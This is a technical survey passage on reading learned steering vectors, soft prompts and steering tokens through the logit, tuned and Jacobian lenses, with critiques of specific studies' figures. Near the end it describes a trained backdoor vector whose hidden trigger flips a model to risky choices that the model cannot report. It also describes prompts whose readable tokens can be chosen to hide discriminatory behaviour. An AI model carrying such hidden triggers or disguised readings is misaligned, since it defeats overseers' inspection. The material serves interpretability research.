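Early layers may also store information in coordinates that W_U isn't suited to decode. Belrose and colleagues found that the pattern of variation in Pythia 12B's hidden states differs more between layers that are farther apart, and that the final layer's pattern often differs sharply from those before it. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the latest input token.

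They also found that the lens favours some tokens regardless of the text. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens's average token probabilities differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average token probabilities of two Pythia models of very different sizes differed by only 0.0068 bits. This bias matters less for a vector than for a state, because part of it comes from leaving out what the later layers add on average, and that part cancels when we subtract the run without the vector.

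The drift in coordinates doesn't cancel. An early direction can affect the output in a different form only if a later layer reads it and writes something else, and this conversion is part of J − I. This mismatch could account for the programming terms at layer 2.

A vector can also act through directions that have almost no direct effect on any logit, because W_U barely amplifies them. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes such directions in the smallest GPT-2. The researchers split the model's 768-dimensional space into perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly W_U amplifies them. The amplification drops to almost nothing around the 755th direction.

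Some neurons in the model's last layer (units of the feed-forward part, each with its own output vector) write almost entirely in these directions. They lengthen the state, so the final normalisation shrinks all the logits. This makes the model less confident but hardly changes its ranking of tokens.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed neurons one at a time at their average value, using 25,600 tokens of text, once with the normalisation free to adjust and once with its divisor held constant. The two versions gave similar results for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for six "entropy neurons". In some cases, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. They also found entropy neurons in Llama 2, Gemma and other families, in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

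The logit lens would still produce 50 top tokens for such a vector, because any set of scores has a highest 50. This matters for reasoning vectors because confidence affects accuracy. Without any vector, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 14.3% when it drew each token at random according to its probability, and 24.8% when it always chose the most likely token. A vector that only made the model more confident could therefore raise accuracy considerably without favouring any word. Sinii and colleagues suggest that single-layer vectors perform worse than all-layer ones partly because they reduce this randomness too little.

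They don't report what share of their vectors' squared length lies in directions that have little effect on the logits through W_U, but anyone with the vectors can calculate it. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the 40 directions with the least effect contain about 1% of a random vector's squared length. A much larger share in a learned vector would be a reason to distrust its token list.

In earlier layers, the attention and feed-forward parts apply their own matrices to the state, so they may respond strongly to a direction that W_U filters out. Stolfo and colleagues studied the last layer of ordinary models, so their results don't show whether learned vectors use such directions.

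### Readings that include the later layers

Several methods approximate the effect of the later layers by transforming the vector before applying W_U. The formulas below omit the gains, but each method should include them.

| Reading | Token scores | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | W_U s | Only the vector and the model's weights |
| Tuned lens | W_U A s | A trained matrix A for each layer |
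| Jacobian lens | W_U J̄ s | An average Jacobian J̄ for each layer |
| Measured shift | W_U × average final shift | Running the model with and without the vector |

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, learns a matrix A and an offset b for each layer. They are trained so that Ah + b, sent through the final normalisation and W_U, gives probabilities close to the model's final ones. The tuned lens's predictions are less biased than the logit lens's and closer to the model's output. For a vector, the offset cancels, so only A matters. Training used 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 65 million in total. For Llama 3.1 8B, each matrix would contain about 17 million numbers.

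A tuned lens trained on one model can also work on related models. Belrose and colleagues trained one on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and used it on Vicuna, a chat model made from LLaMA. On chat conversations, it did no worse than a lens trained on Vicuna. A tuned lens may therefore give nearly the same reading for two models that respond differently to the same vector.

A can also mislead because it learns to predict the output from the state, which can contain clues to the output that the model isn't using at that point. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that when a model has worked out an intermediate result without writing it, the tuned lens tends to skip that result and show the final answer. However, Belrose and colleagues found that directions that strongly influenced their lens tended to influence the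 model too.

A may also fail to correct the reading of a learned vector, because training starts with A as the identity matrix and adjusts it only for directions that occur in ordinary states. If the vector points in a direction that ordinary states lack, A barely changes it, and the reading is close to the logit lens's.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic replace A with an average of the actual Jacobian. They compute how the final-layer state at each position depends on the earlier-layer state at that position and every position before it, then average over all these pairs of positions and over 1,000 texts. The resulting Jacobian lens ranks the tokens that a vector makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later in the text. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cautions against treating such a ranking as a prediction of the next token.

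Averaging over pairs of positions suits a vector that steering adds at every position. If every pair counts equally and the texts have the same length, J̄s is proportional to the average first-order shift from adding s at all positions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives another way to understand a token's score, as the dot product of the vector with the direction in which a small push raises that token's logit fastest, on average over contexts.

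The top of this ranking can still fill with spellings of one word. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also approximate a vector as a sum of a few token directions, usually no more than 25, which gives a less repetitive list. They apply this method to steering vectors as well as states. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports both the ranking and the approximation for the directions it studies.

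The Jacobian lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens recovers readable content where the logit lens does not, though Gurnee and colleagues still found the logit lens quite useful and only somewhat less reliable. Their Jacobian lens readings were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the most informative layers in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 lie between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth.

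If the same range held for Llama 3.1 8B, it would run from about layer 12 to layer 29. The Jacobian lens could then be used to check the words about correctness at layer 17, but probably not the programming terms at layer 2. *U-Space* (2026) describes a variant, the R-Lens, that changes how errors accumulate in computing the derivatives and gives cleaner readings of earlier layers.

Averaging can also mislead, because the average Jacobian, J̄, need not resemble the Jacobian for any single text. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that J̄ preserves a direction's effect if the effect is large and stays similar across later positions and across contexts. A vector that helps a model check its work might raise the logit for "wait" after a mistake and lower it by the same amount elsewhere. The two effects would then cancel, and "wait" would get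 a score of zero.

We can use the shifts that Sinii and colleagues measured to estimate how much averaging removes. The length of the average shift, divided by the average length of the individual shifts, roughly equals their mean cosine with the average direction. For the layer-2 vectors in the table above, averaging would preserve a little over half of the length at the output. One variant in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) keeps some of the differences between contexts by sorting states into eight clusters at each layer and averaging the Jacobian within each cluster.

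Even a readable list may cover only a small part of a vector. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the directions for various concepts from 16 token directions each, they captured a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance. But that small part had the most effect on what the model reported. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, and they swapped the item's direction for another's. Swapping only the readable part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping only the remainder did so in 5%.

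A reasoning vector may differ in this respect, because its training rewards correct answers rather than naming a concept. Much of the vector's effect could come from the part that a token list doesn't show.

Computing a full Jacobian for a model with 4,096 dimensions takes thousands of backward passes per text, though one set of passes serves every layer and later readings need only a matrix multiplication. A single learned vector s requires only two ordinary runs of the model per text, one with a very small multiple of s added at every position and one without. Dividing the change in the final state by the scaling factor gives the first-order shift for that text.

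Running the model with the vector at full strength takes the same amount of compute and does not require the response to be proportional to the vector's strength. For example, the backtracking vector worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones, so a Jacobian alone could have missed its effect. Averaging the final shifts over a few hundred texts and multiplying by the gains and W_U gives a token list that includes the later layers' effects. Measuring the probability shifts as well accounts for the final rescaling and any resulting change in confidence.

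Such a list depends on the texts, so they should resemble the problems the vector was made for. Both runs must also process the same text, because if the model writes a different word in one run, later differences reflect that word as well as the vector. An average over all positions can hide an effect found only at the start of a solution or after an error, so it helps to average those positions separately.

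Measured shifts describe what a vector does but don't explain which layers are responsible. Comparing s with them shows how far to trust the logit-lens reading, which takes less compute. If s has a high cosine with the average final shift, its logit-lens list describes much of the average effect. If the cosine is close to zero, the list describes a direction that the later layers have largely replaced by the time the model outputs a word.

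## Repeated training: similar answers, different top tokens

Determining whether a token family reflects a skill or just one training run requires comparing separately trained vectors that improve the same model on the same problems. If the family reflects the skill, it should also appear at the top of a second vector's list. Otherwise, the second vector could raise accuracy just as much with quite different words at the top.

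In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) made such a comparison on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained their own vectors without an answer key. The model writes 32 to 64 solutions to each problem, and training treats the most common final answer as correct. Solutions that reach it get one point, and all others lose one. Training adjusts one vector per layer, about 100,000 numbers in total. Each vector is added to the output of its layer's feed-forward part. The layer's last step adds that output to the residual stream, so this is equivalent to adding the vector at the end of the layer, as Sinii and colleagues did.

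A vote can replace the answer key because the model often favours the right answer already. Suppose there are K possible answers, and the correct one is more probable than any other by at least Δ. Vakada and colleagues prove that a vote among G independent solutions then fails with a probability of at most

(K − 1) · exp(−GΔ²/2)

With three possible answers, a lead of 40 percentage points and 64 solutions, that is 1.2%. When the model favours a wrong answer, the vote usually rewards that answer.

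### Two sets of vectors, one set of problems

For comparison, Vakada and colleagues used vectors from a reproduction of Sinii and colleagues' labelled method. They tested both sets on MATH-500, a collection of 500 competition problems, with the same prompts and length limits.

| | Label-free vectors | Labelled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Agreement with the majority answer | Agreement with the known answer |
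| Training algorithm | GRPO | RLOO |
| Training problems | The 500 test problems, without answers | 40,000 from another collection, DeepScaleR |
| Accuracy without vectors | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Accuracy with vectors | 72.0% | 75.6% |

Training used the test problems but not their answers. Similar vectors also raised accuracy on 4,500 other MATH problems, from 46.3% to 70.9%.

The two sets mostly help with the same problems. Without vectors, the model got 266 of the 500 problems wrong. It solved 129 of these with each set, 26 only with the labelled vectors and 17 only with the label-free ones. The overlap is therefore 129 of the 172 problems solved with at least one set, or 0.75. If the two sets fixed problems independently, we would expect about 85 in common and an overlap of 0.39. Vakada and colleagues checked some of the problems where the results differed and found ordinary arithmetic slips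 in the wrong solutions, with no sign of a different approach.

But problems differ in difficulty, so two unrelated methods would also tend to fix the same easy ones. Taking the majority answer from many unsteered solutions, without any training, already gives 73.4% on these problems, so most of either set's gains could come from problems where the model already leaned towards the right answer. An overlap of 0.75 shows that the vectors have similar results but doesn't establish that they work the same way. The overlap between two label-free runs with different random seeds would be a better baseline than the overlap expected under independence.

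### The top tokens

Vakada and colleagues read both sets with the logit lens and printed examples from five depths. They give the depths as percentages, which are consistent with layers 20, 22, 24, 26 and 27, counting from zero.

| Depth | Label-free vectors | Labelled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | solve, solving | noise |
| 81% | Solution, solve | simpl, simplify |
| 89% | solution, boxed | noise |
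| 96% | solve, boxed, Therefore, Thus | noise (not English) |
| 100% | noise and formatting | To, of |

The paper reports that the two sets have no tokens in common at any of these depths. This result is weaker than it sounds, because both lists are readable at only one depth, 81%. There, "solve" and "simplify" are different words, but both would suit a model that works through an equation. At the other depths, only one of the two lists has a theme. We'd also expect the lists to share no tokens unless the vectors point in similar directions.

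The two sets of vectors don't point in similar directions in these late layers. The cosine between them is 0.22 to 0.33 in the earliest layers, falls to 0.01 in later ones and ends at −0.035 in the last layer. Cosines between random directions with 3,584 coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.017, so the early values are far too high to be chance, while the last is barely distinguishable from it. Even at a cosine of 0.33, only 11% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

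The two sets of vectors are therefore most alike in the early layers, where their top tokens are unreadable. Vakada and colleagues describe the label-free vectors as semantic noise through the first 61% of the model's depth. "Solve" appears at about 68%, and "boxed", the command that marks the final answer, is the top token at 86% to 89%. If the two sets share a mechanism, it may well be in the early layers, while the readable tokens come from later layers, where the sets differ.

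It is also unclear which tokens the label-free vectors favour in the last layer. Vakada and colleagues write that connectives such as "Therefore", "Thus" and "First" dominate the final layers. Their table lists "Therefore" and "Thus" at 96% depth, but noise and formatting for the last layer. The text and table could both be right if "final layers" means the last few. The distinction matters because only the last layer's list covers nearly all of a vector's effect on the logits.

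The original study also found connectives one layer before the end of Llama. Here they appear in the same position in the label-free vectors, but not in the reproduction of the labelled method. "To" has recurred more consistently, since Sinii and colleagues found it at the last layer of a related Qwen model after training on either of two datasets.

### Too many differences at once

The two sets were trained with different rewards, algorithms and problems, any of which could explain the different words. The random seed could too. Vakada and colleagues acknowledge the first three differences and don't treat the token lists as proof of what either set computes.

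They also ran a controlled experiment that changed only the reward, keeping the problems, algorithm and number of steps the same. Across three seeds for each reward, majority voting averaged 76.7% and known answers averaged 75.5%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the averages were 79.5% and 77.3%. The answer key therefore made little difference to accuracy at this number of trained parameters. They report no token lists for these runs, although those lists could show where the family of top tokens comes from. If the three seeds for one reward had the same top tokens, the family would come from the training recipe rather than a single run. If the family also appeared under the other reward, that would be evidence that it comes from something broader, though perhaps still only from the 500 problems.

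Sinii and colleagues trained single-layer vectors in separate runs with the same data and reward, so comparing these vectors gives some idea of what repeated training with one recipe can produce. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the shift from the layer-14 vector, after passing through layer 15, has a cosine of 0.53 with the vector trained at layer 15. In Llama, the cosine is 0.29. Separate runs thus produced related directions, and in Qwen they were closer than any Vakada and colleagues measured between their two sets. The comparison between the studies is rough because one trained vectors alone and the other trained them jointly. Still, it suggests that the choice of recipe may explain much of the difference between the label-free and the labelled vectors.

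### The format of the answer

The required answer format can also change the top tokens. Vakada and colleagues trained vectors for a Qwen model that accepts images, using MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about pictures. When the model had to put its final answer in a box, the top token of the last layer's vector was the digit 0, with a cosine of 0.24. Other digits, the letters of multiple-choice answers and a backslash also ranked high, and all of these characters appear in boxed answers. For step-by-step answers, on both MathVista and MATH-500, the vectors' top tokens were negations or connectives.

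A cosine of 0.24 is about three times the highest value we'd expect from a random direction in a vocabulary this large, so the preference for 0 is real. But it is hard to call this preference part of mathematical reasoning, since the vector pushes towards 0 just as strongly when the answer is 7. The vector more likely prepares the model to write the required kind of answer. The connectives could have a similar explanation, because worked solutions contain "therefore" much as answer boxes contain digits.

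Format can also account for some of the improvement in accuracy. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, Vakada and colleagues found that after training, the grading program failed much less often to extract an answer, so part of the gain came from answers it could now read. The same may be true of MATH-500, where "boxed" is among the top tokens. To check, a person could grade the unsteered solutions, including those without a box, and measure how much of the 25-point gain remains.

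Vakada and colleagues also found a case where training made the model answer 0 too often. MathVista contains 49 questions about the age gap between two people in a photograph. Without vectors, the model mostly replied that it couldn't tell, but with them it answered 0 all 49 times and was right once. They seem to have found these zeros with the vectors for step-by-step answers, so the vector with 0 at the top of its list probably comes from a different checkpoint and may not explain them. Training that rewards the majority answer could also produce the zeros without any general preference for 0, if 0 was the most common guess on these questions. Removing the last layer's vector and asking the 49 questions again would separate these explanations for a given checkpoint.

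### Choosing the words in advance

These comparisons leave open how far a vector's tokens can vary without harming its performance. The soft prompts of Khashabi and colleagues give the clearest demonstration that they can vary a lot. The training objective was

task loss + 0.01 × distance from the chosen text

where the distance is the average squared distance between the prompt's vectors and the embeddings of the text. Training also started from those embeddings. The average overlap with the chosen text was at least 94 out of 100 in four of the five tasks, and 86 in the fifth, which asks what type of answer a question requires.

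The chosen text had some influence. Averaged over the five tasks, instructions for an unrelated task lowered accuracy by 2.2% relative to training without the penalty, while random sentences lowered it by only 0.6%. Instructions for the correct task lowered it by 1.6%, more than random sentences did, so making the prompt readable and relevant brought no advantage. One prompt for rating film reviews read exactly as a line of computer code that keeps a number within limits, and it was about as accurate as an ordinary trained prompt.

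Some of the imperfect matches suggest that the task does affect which tokens appear. In two prompts for rating reviews, the word "terrible" replaced part of the chosen text. For example, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep". Accuracy in the printed examples was slightly higher with "terrible" than without it. This fits Lester and colleagues' finding that the names of answer categories appear near ordinary soft prompts. Training may tend to produce relevant neighbours when nothing prevents it.

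Khashabi and colleagues give two reasons why the trick works. Infinitely many vectors have the same nearest token, so fixing the token still leaves a region to search. A soft prompt also enters before the first layer, and a deep network can turn small differences within that region into large differences in output. Their results fit this account. The loss on film reviews fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest, and prompts of four tokens were too short to match the text well and still do the task.

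The first reason applies to steering vectors almost unchanged. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so finding the token with the highest dot product, as Khashabi and colleagues did, is the same arithmetic as a logit lens without the gains. A steering vector's top tokens are also easy to change. The highest cosine for Llama's last-layer vector was 0.12. If a token's row is at right angles to that vector, adding a piece along the row that is 15% as long as the vector raises the token's cosine to 0.15 and ranks it first. The new vector still has a cosine of 0.99 with the old one. Putting ten unrelated tokens at the top this way would leave a cosine of 0.90.

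The second reason depends on where the vector is added. At layer 2 of Llama, 29 layers can still transform the added piece, and further training could probably compensate for any harm it does. After the last layer, the added piece goes directly into the logits. It could still put obscure names at the top of the list without much effect on the text, but if it put common words there, the model would start writing them more often.

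The result is also harder to transfer because a soft prompt consists of many vectors at their own positions, which later layers can attend to or ignore, whereas a steering vector acts at every position. Khashabi and colleagues also had to match only one nearest token per vector, while a reading of a steering vector usually relies on a group of tokens. One could test how much freedom remains by training steering vectors at several layers with a penalty that pulls chosen words into the top 50, then comparing their accuracy with that of vectors trained without the penalty. Until then, the case for applying the soft-prompt result to steering vectors is strongest in the early layers.

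Someone could also choose the words in order to mislead. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a prompt for ranking job applicants and shows customers a harmless reading of it, even though the prompt discriminates against a minority.

### Different directions, same behaviour

Even without a penalty on the words, several vectors at the same layer might have the same effect. Sinii and colleagues tested this because an experiment from 2024 had found more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that made a small chat model write code. That experiment added each new vector at layer 8 of a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. It trained the vector to produce states at layer 16 similar to those a known code-writing vector had produced on one prompt, while keeping it orthogonal to all earlier ones. Orthogonal vectors usually have very different top tokens, so we would learn little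 about the rest from reading any one of them.

Reasoning vectors behaved differently. Sinii and colleagues trained two more vectors at layer 14 and two more at layer 15, each at right angles to the original vector and to the others at that layer. None matched the original's accuracy, and accuracy fell with each additional vector. If only a few directions at these layers work well, repeated training should produce similar vectors with similar top tokens.

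However, the two experiments had different standards for success. A code vector succeeded if the answer contained code, so a weak imitation could count as a success, while a reasoning vector that brought half of the original gain counted as a failure. The code vectors were also trained to copy states, whereas the reasoning vectors were trained through the reward alone. Finally, the code vectors could grow much longer than the original, and several no longer produced any code when shortened to its length, which suggests that they produced the same effect less efficiently.

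The model solves most of the same problems with the label-free vectors as with the labelled ones, even though the two sets are nearly orthogonal in the late layers. This seems at odds with the failure at layers 14 and 15, but each set acts at 28 layers together, and the late-layer vectors may contribute little. Removing the vectors above 70% depth from both sets would show how much of the gain depends on the layers with readable tokens.

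## Which kinds of learned vector read clearly

Reasoning vectors have no label to check their top tokens against, but researchers have also trained vectors for things that can be named beforehand, such as caution, a city or the French language. For these, we can check whether the top tokens match what the vector was trained for. They do for some vectors but not for others, including some trained for behaviours that have obvious words to describe them.

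### A vector for caution

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Engels and colleagues studied models that learn a fact from many fine-tuning examples that never state it. In one task, they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose the safer of two options in invented scenarios, without labels showing which option was safe. Afterwards, the model could report that it was cautious.

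Wang and colleagues applied low-rank adaptation, which can add a different vector at every token, to the feed-forward part of a single layer. They compared the layer's feed-forward output with and without the adapter at the last 20 tokens of two passages, one from the training data and one about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet in 1805. Almost every pair of the 40 resulting differences had a cosine close to 1 or −1. The adapter had learned to add multiples of a single vector, even on the naval passage, which was unrelated to the narrow fine-tuning.

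Wang and colleagues then scaled the 20 differences from the training passage to equal length and averaged them to get what they call a natural steering vector. It falls between a learned and a computed vector, because they used subtraction to recover it from a trained adapter.

Six of the safety vector's top ten tokens at layer 22 relate to reduction: "lowering", "reductions", the Chinese 降低 ("to reduce") and 減少 ("reduction"), a Kannada word for "less", and the Russian fragment пони. Wang and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate the tokens. It translated пони as "lowering", but пони is also the complete Russian word for "pony". Only two tokens, "cautious" and "cautions", refer to caution. The other two are "clarinet" and a Hindi word for "if" or "when".

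Wang and colleagues describe many of these words as related to caution. Someone who didn't know the training task would more likely call the group "reduction", which fits reducing risk but would fit a vector about falling prices equally well. But these can't just be words that training rewarded, because the model only had to pick an option. The connectives in the reasoning vectors, by contrast, also occur in the solutions that earned a reward.

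The scores are low, between 0.07 and 0.08. Wang and colleagues label them logits in the table but elsewhere describe them as cosine similarities. If they are cosines, they are barely above chance. Gemma 3 12B has 3,840 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so a random direction's top token would score about 0.074 and its tenth about 0.064. The evidence that the vector means something therefore comes from which words rank highest rather than from their scores.

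For a broader check, Wang and colleagues judged which of the top ten tokens of the safety and risk vectors at layers 20 to 29 were related to safety or risk. Many layers had readable lists, and the share of relevant tokens fell at roughly the same layers where the vectors became less effective. But the judges knew what each vector was for, and the paper reports no count for random vectors.

They also trained steering vectors from scratch for the same task. These also had many relevant tokens, but fewer than the natural ones, possibly because each started as a random vector of length 1, some of which may have remained after training. An adapter with default settings, by contrast, starts by adding nothing. In another of their tasks, five training runs that differed only in the random seed produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another, which leftover starting values could partly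 explain. Subtracting the starting vector before projecting would show how much it obscures the reading.

### A city, a function and a backdoor

For the other tasks, Wang and colleagues found no readable natural vectors.

| What the vector stands for | Training examples | Most effective layer | Top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution or risk | Choices between a safe and a risky option | 22 | Related words at many layers |
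| Tokyo | Distances and directions between other cities and a code name such as "City 12345" | 15 | No theme |
| The function 3x + 2 | Inputs and outputs of a function with a code name | 2 | No theme |

Unlike the function, which might have no obvious words, Tokyo has many, such as "Tokyo", "Japan" and 東京. None of them was among the vector's top ten tokens, which included "teger", "URI", "engender" and "arrer". The top ten scores ranged from 0.072 to 0.059, no higher than those of a random direction. Yet with adapters at layers 14 to 16, the model could at least sometimes identify the city or answer questions about it.

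The layer may matter more than the subject. Wang and colleagues read the caution vectors from layer 20 onwards, while the Tokyo vector worked at layer 15, so the two can't be compared directly at the same layer. The vectors may also have different functions. When the researchers trained vectors for cities directly, they added them only at the tokens of the code name. Such a vector has to change what later layers retrieve about "City 12345". The right answer might be "Japan", a compass direction or a number, depending on the question, so there is no reason for the vector to favour any of them.

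A fourth task involved a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make the model choose the risky option when a trigger was present and the safe one otherwise. Although they always added the same vector at the last token before the answer, the model chose correctly on almost all new examples of the same kind. It mostly couldn't report that it had a backdoor.

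They propose that the vector changes the last token's attention queries, which makes the model copy risk-related information from the trigger if there is one. As preliminary evidence, they restored the original model's queries at the last token in every layer, and the trigger stopped working. A vector that works this way doesn't need readable top tokens, because the attention heads copy the information from elsewhere in the text.

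### Steering tokens

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained vectors for 15 behaviours that a program can check, such as answering in French, using 10 to 50 words or writing in capitals. Each vector is the embedding of a new token placed after the user's prompt. To train it, they ran the same frozen model with the instruction in words and with the new token instead, and adjusted the token's embedding until both runs gave similar probabilities for the answer.

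They also trained a composition token to go between two behaviour tokens and make the model follow both. They trained it on pairs drawn from 11 of the behaviours. When at least one behaviour was new to the composition token, Qwen3-8B followed both in 76.9% of answers. The figure was 66.4% with the ordinary embedding of "and" in its place, and 62.1% with nothing between the two behaviour tokens.

To interpret the tokens, Radevski and colleagues looked for the ordinary tokens with the most similar embeddings in Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. This input-side method, which Lester and colleagues applied to soft prompts, is not a logit lens.

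The token for each language was closest to that language's name, with cosines between 0.44 and 0.52. The length tokens were closest to numbers from their instructions, such as "50" and "70". The composition token's nearest neighbours had cosines of only 0.09 to 0.10, slightly above the 0.07 expected for the best match to a random direction in these models. But Radevski and colleagues found no interpretable group among these neighbours.

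The starting values could produce most of this contrast between behaviours that have words of their own and a procedure that has none. Each behaviour token started as the average of the embeddings of the words in its instruction. If n embeddings have equal length and are at right angles to one another, their average has a cosine of 1/√n with each. "Answer in French." is about four tokens long, counting the full stop, which gives 0.50, so the reported cosines are about what one would expect before any training. Training may still have had an effect, because in this idealised case "Answer" would be as close to the behaviour token as "French". But if rare words have longer embeddings, they could dominate the average even without training.

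The composition token started at zero, and a penalty kept it at right angles to the behaviour tokens it was trained with. Radevski and colleagues therefore expected it to be far from the vocabulary and don't present the distance as a finding. But the penalty rules out only 11 of the model's 4,096 dimensions and doesn't prevent the token from moving towards "and" or "both", so it is mildly informative that this didn't happen.

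In a smaller Qwen model, they also tried starting the composition token from the embedding of "and". With the penalty, this version handled 70.8% of the new pairs, compared with 69.1% for the version that started at zero. They don't report its nearest tokens. If it stayed close to "and", two tokens that do the same job about equally well would have quite different readings, much like the soft prompts of Khashabi and colleagues. Training a French token from zero would show whether training alone brings it close to "French".

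### Can the lens predict which vectors will work?

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied the logit lens to the model's ordinary states at a given layer before making any steering vector. The resulting measure, A_lin, is the share of prompts for which the correct next token ranks first in the whole vocabulary.

To compare concepts fairly, Billa built 25 families of prompts. Each family has two possible single-token answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "solid" and "liquid", and one of them is the target. The steering vector is the average state on prompts with the target answer minus the average state on prompts with the other answer. Billa added this vector to the prompts with the other answer and measured how much the probability of the target rose.

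In five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, a family's best A_lin at any layer correlated with its largest rise in probability. The rank correlation across 23 or 24 families, depending on the model, was 0.86 to 0.91, where 1 means that both measures put the families in the same order. Within single families, the correlation across layers was 0.63 to 0.92.

These correlations are less surprising than they look, because the predictor and the measure of success use the same answer tokens. Let m_T be the average state on target prompts and m_O the average on the others, so that the steering vector is d = m_T − m_O. Let u_T and u_O be the rows of the two answers in W_U, with the normalisation gains included. Then

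u_T·d − u_O·d = (u_T − u_O)·m_T + (u_O − u_T)·m_O

The first term on the right is positive if the lens favours the target answer on target prompts, and the second is positive if it favours the other answer on the other prompts. Both conditions hold when A_lin is 1, so a perfect score guarantees that the vector favours the target answer over the other one, even before anyone runs the model with the vector.

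Billa also found that the remaining layers usually preserve this preference. The experiment doesn't show that A_lin can predict whether a vector will make a model more careful or better at arithmetic, because these correlations counted only a rise in the probability of one answer token as success. Billa acknowledges the restriction to single-token answers and leaves a systematic test on longer ones to future work.

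Many families with an A_lin near zero also barely respond to steering, which inflates the correlation. Among families with a best A_lin above 0.1, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stays at 0.84 or higher in the other three models. Each of these figures is based on only 9 to 14 families. Across layers, depth confounds the correlation because both A_lin and the effect of steering increase towards the output. In five larger families tested on Gemma, the pooled correlation was 0.51 after Billa controlled for depth.

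Billa also projected the steering vectors themselves, which is the method used to read learned vectors. In three models, the target token's score correlated with the rise in probability at 0.73 to 0.84, somewhat less than A_lin did. The table gives some of the results for Gemma-2-2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens.

| Answers | Rank of the target in the vector's token list | Length of the vector | Rise in the target's probability |
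|---|---|---|---|
| Metal / wood | 1 | 132.8 | 0.167 |
| Solid / liquid | 1 | 117.2 | 0.146 |
| Day / night | 1 | 97.1 | 0.064 |
| Singular / plural | 1 | 38.4 | 0.050 |
| Europe / Asia | 3 | 112.5 | 0.198 |
| Mammal / bird | 8 | 57.8 | 0.132 |
| Even / odd | 15,198 | 13.9 | 0.006 |
| Natural / artificial | 220,916 | 2.4 | 0.000 |

In the first four rows, the target is the vector's top token, yet the largest effect is more than three times the smallest. So a clear reading shows the direction of the effect but not its size. In the last two rows, the target is far down the vector's list of tokens, and steering has almost no effect.

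Billa attributes the failure for "even" and "odd" to the vector's direction. But that vector is also about an eighth as long as the one for continents, so it might have had little effect even if it pointed the right way. Lengthening it would test this. (The main text gives a rank of 13,440 instead of 15,198. It also cites "he" and "she" as a failure, with a rise of only 0.012, whereas an appendix lists a rise of 0.151, one of the largest.)

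Billa advises against this kind of steering if A_lin stays below 0.05 at every layer. In the five larger families, A_lin was zero through layer 15 of Gemma's 26 layers, and vectors added at the middle layer had almost no effect. This advice doesn't apply to learned vectors. Wang and colleagues' vectors for a numerical function worked best in early layers, and some of the strongest single-layer reasoning vectors were near the middle of the network. A vector made by subtraction is only the difference between average states, but training can find one that works through the later layers even if its tokens mean nothing.

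### Directions computed from labelled texts

A direction's top tokens may not describe the concept used to label its training examples. Xenos and colleagues computed directions for concepts ranging from surprise to programming terms, and tested what happens when the examples of a concept also share a topic. They sorted instructions into five topic groups and, for ten concepts, built training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one group.

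The computed direction then had a cosine of 0.849 with that topic's direction, so about 72% of its squared length lay along the topic. The topic would probably dominate a logit-lens reading, which could still look coherent. Steering also got worse, and the average score for expressing the concept in fluent, relevant text fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2.

Xenos and colleagues' own method keeps only the part of the direction in the subspace where the target's states vary more than those of other concepts. This reduced the cosine with the topic to 0.071 and raised the score back to 0.543, without using topic labels. A learned vector could also pick up a shared topic if that helps with the training examples. Comparing its token lists before and after such a filter would show which words depend on the topic, provided the filtered vector still works.

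Vishnyakov and Gaintseva's directions for detecting machine-written text are a favourable case for the lens, because such text differs from human writing partly in its choice of words. Even so, the tokens on the machine-written side at layers 14 to 18 of GPT-Neo included "astical", "ermanent" and "ebted". Vishnyakov and Gaintseva describe these as fragments of formal or emphatic vocabulary, but the fragments themselves are not formal.

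To measure how much recognisable style could explain, they also built a simple detector, guided partly by the token lists, that counts features such as dashes, formal connectives and casual hedges like "kinda". Given one machine-written and one human text, it ranked them correctly 76% to 82% of the time on the MIRAGE collection and 88% to 91% of the time on DetectRL. The full detector, which uses the directions at all layers, did better by 13 to 24 percentage points on MIRAGE and 9 to 12 on DetectRL.

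The words therefore seem to describe only part of what the directions detect. The gap does not precisely measure what the lens leaves out, because some of it could come from style features that the simple detector failed to count.

These directions are a classifier's weights, and Billa's results also show why one shouldn't assume such weights would steer a model. A classifier could tell target prompts from the others with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma, including early layers where steering did nothing. For sequences such as the months of the year, steering at the classifier's most accurate layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, while steering at the best layer raised it by 0.350. A classifier can use any difference between two sets of states, whether or not later layers respond to it.

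### Does the behaviour need its own vocabulary?

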